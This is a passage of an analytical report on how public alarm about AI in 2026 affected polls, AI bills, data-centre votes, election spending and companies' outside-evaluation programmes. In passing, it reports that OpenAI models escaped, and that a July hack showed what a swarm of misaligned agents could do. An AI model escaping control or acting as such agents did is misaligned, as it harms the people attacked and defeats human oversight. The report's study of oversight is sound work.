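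A gradual build-up of public unease does not explain the earlier warnings very well, however. If receptiveness alone decided how far a warning spread, Sharma's in February 2026 should have reached more people than Leike's in 2024, but its reported figure is about a sixth of Leike's. Timing might explain this, since opinion on data centres was only just turning when Sharma resigned and the summer's incidents were still to come. But the July letter did not cause a comparable stir either, even though its signatories wrote after OpenAI's models had escaped, when data centres were already unpopular.

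The letter also weakens the endorsement explanation, because Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, giving it far more inside support than Coxon had. One difference is that the signatories asked for tools to pace development, while Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone and gave odds. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive", but it also lists similar odds that Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had given before.

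Hubinger's reply may have mattered because he defended his employer's efforts while agreeing with its critic. Readers often suspect former employees of holding a grudge and chief executives of advertising. Some still took Hubinger's post for marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

In the first round of research for *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. An endorsement by staff might therefore raise concern mainly among liberals, although Engagious tested the names of company heads, not employees.

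Hubinger replied within about a day of Coxon's first post, so hourly view counts, rather than daily totals, are needed to show how much of the growth came before the reply. If views were already doubling every hour and continued at the same rate, Hubinger's endorsement probably added little. A sudden acceleration after the reply would suggest that the endorsement helped, although a large account might have shared the post at the same moment.

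Luck is the hardest explanation to rule out. As in Granovetter's example of the crowd, two nearly identical situations can end very differently. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade starts more easily when the audience is primed, so unease may have made a large reaction more likely while chance decided which warning set it off. The comparison is also biased, because people chose Coxon's case after it had spread. Hundreds of other warnings with the same arguments may have appeared on X that week and reached almost no readers.

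Five warnings that differ in their authors, wording, timing and form can't show which of these explanations is right. The most useful evidence would be a list of every safety-related resignation and open letter since 2023, regardless of how much attention each received. If warnings since the summer of 2026 usually got more attention than earlier ones, priming would be the better explanation. If most still got little attention and a few got an extraordinary amount, chance would look more important.

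The evidence so far favours a mixture of explanations. Unease and the summer's incidents probably made a large reaction more likely, but they don't explain why it happened in September rather than after the July letter.

### Did the warnings change opinion?

Polls can show what the warnings changed only if the same question was asked before and after 8 September, and few pollsters had asked one at the right time. The table lists the closest comparisons, including the Quinnipiac and October Economist/YouGov results discussed earlier.

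| Question | Group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov) | Liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| | Conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| AI is moving too fast (Economist/YouGov) | All adults | 71% (May 2026) | 71% (October 2026) |
| | Democrats | 77% | 82% |
| | Republicans | 68% | 59% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | All adults | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (late September 2026) |
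| View of AI, favourable minus unfavourable (Navigator) | All adults | −9 (September 2026) | +1 (October 2026) |
| | Republicans | −1 | +15 |

National opinion hardly moved on the speed of AI or on its effect on daily life, but the partisan gap on speed widened. In May, YouGov (2026) found Democrats nine points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. By early October the gap was 23 points. If the two polls used the same wording, an increase this large is more than sampling error would usually produce in groups of several hundred people. It is consistent with people having heard both the warnings and Trump's reply and taken sides by party.

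But the summer's incidents and the election campaign also fell between the two polls, so the warnings may not have caused the whole shift. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a 19-point rise among liberals over an even longer period, three years, and most of it could have come before Coxon resigned. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* said the wording of YouGov's 2023 question was likely to bias the answers. If YouGov kept the wording, the same bias would affect both results, so the change between them is more reliable than either result alone.

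Navigator's surveys were closer together in time, but opinion of AI improved between them, the opposite of what a frightening warning would produce. Between September and 1–5 October, the share with a favourable view rose from 42% to 46%, and the share with an unfavourable view fell from 51% to 45%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would produce a change this large in net favourability about once in 50 pairs of surveys.

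Republicans probably account for more than half of that recovery. Their balance fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September, then rose to +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, it fell from +10 to −10, then rose to +12. These groups may have been alarmed for a few weeks and then reassured, either by Trump or because the news passed. This explanation requires the September survey to have come after Coxon's posts. If it came earlier, the low point reflects the summer's incidents instead.

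Other pollsters' headlines also suggest that worry rose during September. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered a survey of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Quinnipiac's result the following week was steady, so the rise may not have been large on every question.

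Britain would be a useful comparison, because people there read many of the same warnings but are less likely to follow an American president's lead. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry after the September warnings. If British concern rose across parties and stayed high while Republican concern fell back, that would suggest that Trump's intervention, rather than fading news coverage, caused the American decline in concern.

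The Axios-CivicScience index can't measure the effect of the warnings, because it began in October. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a first value of 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, based on more than 7,300 responses between 1 and 26 October. The index also combines six questions, including support for new data centres and expected effects on jobs, so it could fall after a round of layoffs even if nobody worried more about extinction. Its monthly releases from December should make the next episode easier to measure.

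### Did attention fade?

No published monthly count of stories about AI risk appears to cover all of August to November 2026, so the evidence on coverage is partial. In early October, 83% of Americans told Navigator they were hearing news about AI, and a third said it was an equal mix of positive and negative. Yet 59% had heard little or nothing about Trump's recent moves on AI, including the summit with company leaders and an order renaming the technology. *60 Minutes* was still asking the president about AI's dangers in November, so the subject had not left the news entirely.

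Researchers could fill the gap by applying the methods used for earlier coverage to each week from July onwards. They would need to separate stories about the danger from stories about Trump's reply, because the two may have pushed opinion in different directions.

Without such a count, it is risky to estimate the persistence of concern from this episode. AI's favourability among Republicans fell by 18 points between December and September, and only 2 points of that fall remained in October. Treating the recovery as simple fading would imply a monthly persistence of about 0.1, compared with 0.9 in the earlier worked example. But favourability is not the same as concern, and Trump argued against the warnings throughout the month. A modeller who ignored his opposition would underestimate how long alarm could last after a warning that no party leader disputed.

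## When does public opinion change AI regulation?

In September 2026, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but no federal law requires them to. Gaps like this between opinion and law are common, and political scientists have measured them for decades.

### Do laws follow opinion?

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, collected 357 cases from 1935 to 1979 in which Americans' views on a policy had changed significantly, and checked whether the policy then changed in the same direction. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of all cases, and in about two-thirds of the cases where policy changed. The match was closest for large, lasting shifts of opinion on salient issues. They concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but warned against assuming that government is responsive in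 general.

Gilens and Page (2014), however, found in *Testing Theories of American Politics* that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence on US government policy, while average citizens had almost none. They took 1,779 proposed policies from surveys between 1981 and 2002 and estimated how many people at different income levels supported each one. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and whether the government adopted each policy within four years, then analyzed all of this in one statistical model.

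Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Their support for the 1,779 policies correlated at 0.94. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien report in *When do the Rich Win?* that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of them, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that citizens who win only because the affluent agree with them did not cause the victory.

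Gilens had also looked separately at policies on which support differed between income groups by more than 10 points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) shows how this can hide the influence of poorer people. Suppose the rich prefer two policies that 20% and 40% of the poor support, and the government adopts such policies 30% and 40% of the time. The poor prefer two others, which 50% and 70% of them support and which the government adopts 25% and 35% of the time. Within each pair, adoption rises by five points for every ten more points of support from the poor. Across all four policies, this relationship almost disappears, because the government adopts the pair the rich prefer more often, even though fewer of the poor support it.

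Enns reanalysed the full data, treating the public as a single group. Public support and business support both predicted adoption, with coefficients of 3.11 and 2.37, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on these coefficients, when interest groups are as hostile as they ever were in the data, the probability of adoption rises from about 2% when the public is least supportive to 33% when it is most supportive. If the groups are also fully in favour, the probability is 94%. So popular policies can pass against organised opposition, but usually don't. These results are associations, and Enns does not claim to have found the true model.

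The data also don't measure AI billionaires' influence, because "affluent" here means the 90th percentile of family income, about $155,000 in 2022.

Matsusaka's *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy* compared policy with majority opinion on ten issues in all 50 American states. The two matched 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The match rate was 17 to 19% higher in states that let citizens put laws on the ballot. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) found a match only about half the time across 39 policies, though opinion had a stronger effect on salient ones. It measured salience by newspaper coverage, so some of that effect may come from officials reacting directly to the news.

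### Do voters follow their leaders instead?

John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people form political opinions from the messages of politicians and experts, accepting those that fit their existing loyalties. They answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind first. Attentive citizens tend to shift their opinions in the same direction when leaders agree and to split by party when leaders do.

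In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people several times to test whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. When people learned that a favoured candidate disagreed with them on a policy, they more often changed their view of the policy than their view of the candidate. A single survey could not distinguish the two explanations, because voters and politicians would agree in either case.

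This could explain why Democrats and Republicans switched positions on AI after Trump took office. It also means that a politician who appears to respond to public concern may have helped create it. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that television commentators, experts and popular presidents moved Americans' policy preferences towards their own positions. Unpopular presidents did not, and interest groups tended to push opinion away from theirs, so an expensive industry campaign could backfire.

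### What happened to the main AI bills?

The table shows the status of each attempt to make or delay AI rules as of early December 2026. The poll questions differed, so the support column is only a rough guide.

| Case | Public support | Salience | Organised opposition | Lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 59–70% in supporters' polls, 28% in an opponent's | Low | Most large AI companies, investors, some Democrats in Congress | 7 months to the veto | Vetoed in September 2024 |
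| SB 53, California | Probably similar | Low | Weaker, and Anthropic was in favour | A year after the veto | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 84% in a poll that supporters cited | Low | Industry groups and investors | 6 months from passage to signature | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal override of state AI laws | About three to one against | Low with voters, high with state officials | States, unions, consumer and safety groups | 19 months so far | No override law |
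| Delay to the EU AI Act | Most Europeans want careful management of AI | Low | Consumer and rights groups | 7 months from proposal to approval | Main high-risk duties moved to December 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 12–30% want development to stop | Low, rising in September 2026 | AI companies and the president | 3 months so far | Not passed |
| Data-centre restrictions | About 70% oppose a data centre nearby | High locally | Developers, building unions | Often months | Many local bans and delays |

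California comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on two bills by the same senator, Scott Wiener, exactly a year apart. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if they failed. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models by size instead of by how people used them.

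SB 53 dropped the shutdown and liability provisions. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it legally protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom had commissioned an expert report that recommended more transparency, which gave him a reason to sign. There is no sign that Californians cared much more about AI in 2025 than in 2024, so the bill's milder provisions and the weaker opposition better explain the different result.

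The polls on SB 1047 also gave Newsom little guidance. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found between 59% and 70% support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support. Few voters had heard of SB 1047, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

New York's process was similar. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines. Public support may have helped both laws pass, but companies had more influence on their contents.

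Opponents of state laws have had less success in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development in exchange for audits of four leading companies twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

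The public opposed a federal override of state AI laws, but so did state legislators and governors of both parties, who want to keep their own powers. When the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, Fiefia campaigned against AI money and won a state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The dispute was still going on in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, which helped the public's side against the override and hurt it on federal safety standards.

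In June 2026 the EU approved changes to its AI Act that loosened some rules and tightened others. The changes postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months, although Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI still began in August. The same package banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). These apps have identifiable victims and few respectable defenders. Companies had argued that the high-risk rules would make Europe less competitive, and the benefits of those rules are spread thinly over people who may never learn that an AI system assessed them.

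Critics who consider the Act too demanding also attacked the delay. Raposo (2026), for example, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. A modeller should therefore count the delay as a temporary fall in regulation, not a repeal.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most direct response to fears of losing control of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The full bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats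 will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto it.

### Why did data centres get a faster response?

Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by November it was changing local law. Residents could link the buildings to their own electricity bills, water, noise and land. They could also go to a council meeting or sign a petition, which is harder to do about a model being trained in another state.

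According to Lichtenberg, the tracking group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. A delayed project may still go ahead, and opposition may be only one of several reasons for a delay. The quarter began before national opinion turned, so that shift can't have caused all of the setbacks. Early local fights may have made news and helped turn opinion elsewhere, which would be reinforcing feedback.

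Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both welcomed data centres. Lichtenberg reports that both moved to pause or restrict them over the summer, but gives no details. Abbott does not seem to have imposed a statewide halt, since *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, was calling on him to impose one. Hinojosa won in November.

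Voters then decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, where some towns banned all data centres and others only those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ruddock counts thirteen states instead of Trapnell's ten, perhaps by including other kinds of measure. Some of the votes, including several in Illinois, were advisory, so they show political pressure but are not yet policy.

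These results are hard to explain if voters simply follow their leaders. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a *Newsweek* scorecard that runs from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On data centres, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If voters had followed them, Republican areas should have been far more welcoming. Instead, several Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote, and a bipartisan group of residents had organised many of them. Leaders may still have mattered later, once Democratic candidates had made data centres a campaign issue.

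The effect of public opinion on regulation depends heavily on how voters can act on it. In Georgia, voters elect the commissioners who regulate electricity companies, and anger over bills helped Democrats win two of the five seats in 2025 and a third seat in 2026. Democrats now control the commission for the first time since 1996.

Local bans on data centers regulate buildings, not AI models. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters' main reasons were energy bills, land use and local control. A company can also build in the next county or abroad. A modeller who counted these bans as AI safety rules would greatly overestimate the effect of fear of AI on policy.

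### What did political spending achieve?

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, tried to influence the Congress that will decide on AI rules. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Its largest donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, although Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

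AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and the pro-safety group Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote against regulation.

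The researcher Molly White told NPR that a major aim of this spending was to send a message to candidates thinking of taking a position on AI rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). This gives companies a way to affect policy without changing public opinion. One industry-funded advertisement in Texas praised a candidate as a "Trump conservative" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). When a candidate wins after a campaign like this, the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI, but the winner still knows who paid for the advertisements.

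The threat seems to have weakened by autumn. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In the largest of those, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

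| Race | AI-linked spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham, from the industry-backed side | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from the safety-backed side | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary, from the safety-backed side | Marques lost the general election |

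Party explains these defeats better than AI does, because most Republicans backed by either network lost in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine losses for the cryptocurrency and AI industries in the first twelve competitive races called. However, cryptocurrency groups supplied about $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side, all of it in Ohio's Senate race. To isolate the effect of AI money, a researcher would have to compare these seats with similar ones where the networks spent nothing.

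AI did not decide the election as a whole either. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. But the results suggest that supporting AI regulation was not dangerous for candidates, and believing this could be enough to make legislators bolder.

### Which conditions strengthen the link?

Public opinion had the most effect where people could see how they would be harmed and had a direct way to act. Organised opposition mattered at least as much as the level of public support. For example, California's companies could accept SB 53, and few people would defend nudifier apps in public. It also helped when an institution had its own reasons to support the public's position, as when states resisted a federal override of their AI laws.

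The number of approvals required may matter more than any of these. Suppose a proposal has a 70% chance of passing each stage. A local ballot measure that needs one approval would pass 70% of the time, while a bill that needs a committee, two chambers and a president would pass only 24% of the time if the chances are independent. The same public opinion would then appear nearly three times as effective in a town as in Washington. The constant *k* in the earlier policy equation, which sets how quickly politicians turn concern into rules, therefore needs a different value for each level of government.

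Slow routes also require lasting concern. At the monthly persistence of 0.9 used earlier, most of a sudden rise in concern would remain at a local vote a few months later, but only 28% would remain after a year, when a legislature might be ready to act. This is consistent with Page and Shapiro's result for large, stable changes, and with the many statements and few laws that followed September 2026.

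On these grounds, a federal version of SB 53 has a better chance in 2027 than a ban on superintelligence. Companies already have to comply with similar rules in California, several of them want a single national standard, and Democrats could offer one without asking voters to rank AI above the cost of living. The hardest part would be that, in return for their support, the companies want the federal law to replace the state ones.

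## When does public opinion change what AI companies do?

No US federal law required AI companies to let outsiders inspect their work in 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI both announced programmes to allow it within ten weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already been working inside Anthropic for almost four weeks when Coxon resigned. This makes the timing of the announcements weaker evidence that public alarm moved the companies faster than it moved Congress.

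### Pressure without a law

The political economist David Baron uses the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's conduct directly, without going through government. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), Baron and Daniel Diermeier describe a campaign as a demand backed by a threat of harm to the company. One simple way to write the company's choice is that it gives in when

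*c* < *pH*

Here *c* is the cost of giving in, *H* is the harm the campaign could do, and *p* is how much more likely that harm becomes if the company refuses.

Suppose the company would lose 50 units if the harm occurred, and refusing a demand makes the harm 10 percentage points more likely. The company will then accept any demand that would lose it less than 5 units. It would admit outside evaluators at a loss of 1 unit but refuse to stop developing new models at a loss of 100, even if refusing made the harm certain. Campaigns should therefore win concessions much more often when the company loses little by making them.

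Some campaigns have won expensive concessions from companies. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories that activists targeted in the 1990s for making clothes and shoes for Western brands. Real wages rose much more there than in comparable factories, with no significant loss of jobs, though profits fell and small plants became more likely to close. An early version of the study put the rise for unskilled workers at 50%, but that included the effect of a minimum wage that had doubled under US government pressure. Shoppers could easily switch to another brand of shoe, and researchers could check what the factories paid. A campaign about the danger that an AI company loses control of a model would have neither advantage.

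Companies may also act early to prevent a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, but organising to get it passed would cost 6. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 4, the law would add only 6, so campaigning for it would no longer be worthwhile. The public gains a net 4 either way, but by acting first the companies avoid the stricter rules.

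Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. However, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members of the chemical industry's own safety programme improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members that did nothing. Together, the studies suggest that the threat of a law can change what companies do, but that a joint promise without penalties may mostly improve an industry's image.

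### Customers

Customer protests can change an AI company's decisions within days. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. But the protest did not improve safety, because users were asking for the return of a model they liked, which critics considered dangerously flattering.

The clearest case of alarm changing a product involves a smaller company, Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with the chatbots. Parents had sued over the deaths of teenagers, and the announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. Few companies name outside pressure as a reason so openly. The harm also had identifiable victims, and the remedy affected only some of the company's users.

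### Staff and recruits

Researchers who can build the most capable models are scarce, which gives them more influence than most employees have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, rivals become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

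If Amodei is right, public concern could affect companies through how a few hundred people respond to job offers, even without a boycott or a change in any poll. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and he does not name the practices or the rivals. A researcher could test the claim by finding out when each company adopted a practice and whether it had recently lost recruits to a company that already followed that practice.

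Pressure from staff can change what an AI company does, but the change may not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025, so a model that treated the promise as permanent would have been wrong.

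### Investors

In *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Protests hurt share prices more when they received more media coverage and when they concerned workers or consumers. Coverage can therefore affect a company through its investors even if its customers do nothing.

Investors in AI have mostly rewarded growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company still sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, and the price rose 17% on the first day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Buyers may have taken the warning seriously. Refusing to buy the shares does not protect anyone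 from human extinction, so even a frightened investor has no financial reason to stay away.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be a costly response to alarm, but Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was not left short of money to develop new models.

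### Lawsuits

On 12 November, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. A court order would be binding, unlike anything the companies promised in 2026, but by 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

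Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its material from news coverage. It opens with the July hack of Hugging Face. It then lists attempts on a university's digital library and an Australian health database, and a false report to Philadelphia's police, citing the *New York Times*, the BBC and ABC News. News stories can therefore affect a company by supplying material for a lawsuit, whether or not they worry the public.

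The complaint also uses the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. If that succeeds, company lawyers will have a reason to discourage such warnings, and coverage of AI risk could fall while the danger stays the same.

### Heading off regulation

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, closely resembles the self-regulation that Maxwell and colleagues modelled. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal obligations.

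At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). This is unusually direct evidence that a signatory was thinking about public opinion, but it does not show that Meta acted differently as a result. Trump wanted companies to police themselves, so the threat of new laws came more from Congress, the states and whoever might win the next elections.

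### Did public pressure cause the other actions?

| Action in 2026 | Date | What was binding | Evidence that public pressure was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter on pacing AI | 28 July | Nothing | None in the letter, which followed the July hack |
| Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 12 September | Nothing, though it promised outside evaluators | Alarm came first, but he gives other reasons |
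| White House accord | 29 September | Nothing in law | Zuckerberg mentioned public confidence |
| Anthropic's access for METR | 15 October | Terms agreed with METR | Work began before the September alarm |
| Lawsuit against five companies | 12 November | Nothing unless a court orders it | Plaintiffs cite incidents in the news |
| OpenAI's access for four evaluators | 16 November | Signed agreements of limited scope | Alarm came first, as did a rival's promise |

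The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support a set of tools but does not commit any company to using them. The signatories argue that AI may soon speed up its own development, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) links the letter to OpenAI's security incident, which had frightened specialists well before most of the public noticed it.

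Amodei and other company leaders also signed the letter. Some of the people who could change company policy were asking the government to solve a problem they said they could not solve alone, so the letter was not simply staff putting pressure on management.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind, and neither is public opinion. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the July hack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. The essay came out four days after Coxon resigned, so the outcry may have affected its timing. But Amodei had signed the July letter six weeks earlier, which suggests his views were already changing.

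Sam Altman promised evaluators the same "employee-like" access at OpenAI on the day Amodei's essay appeared. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise followed the July hack, public worry about catastrophe, and Anthropic's announcement. The speed of Altman's reply suggests that Anthropic's announcement influenced him most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", and that OpenAI presented the programme as keeping its commitments under the White House accord.

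A rival's promise and public alarm may work together, because a company that refuses to match a competitor looks worse when people are paying attention. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need internal messages from that week, or a case in which a company made a similar promise when public concern was low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides a partial example. It describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot took place months before the September warnings, so a jump in public concern was not necessary for outside evaluation. The jump may still have helped to turn a one-month pilot into longer and deeper access.

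### Statements, disclosure and development

The companies' statements changed most. Amodei writes in an essay that proposals to slow AI "made little sense" in 2023 but are now necessary. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. In late November Amodei went further and proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

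Disclosure changed less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which publishes its own conclusions. METR's first report under closer access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Few companies would choose to publicise that finding while calling for a slower pace. But according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

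A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Legislators can press a company to disclose more, but the company decides what to hand over unless a law or a court compels it.

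OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

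Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. This criticism is strong if evaluators are meant to replace a regulator, because METR can't stop a release, but weaker if their job is to inform people who can. NPR reports that METR's findings led to calls for new rules on self-improving AI, so evaluators may add to political pressure even without power of their own.

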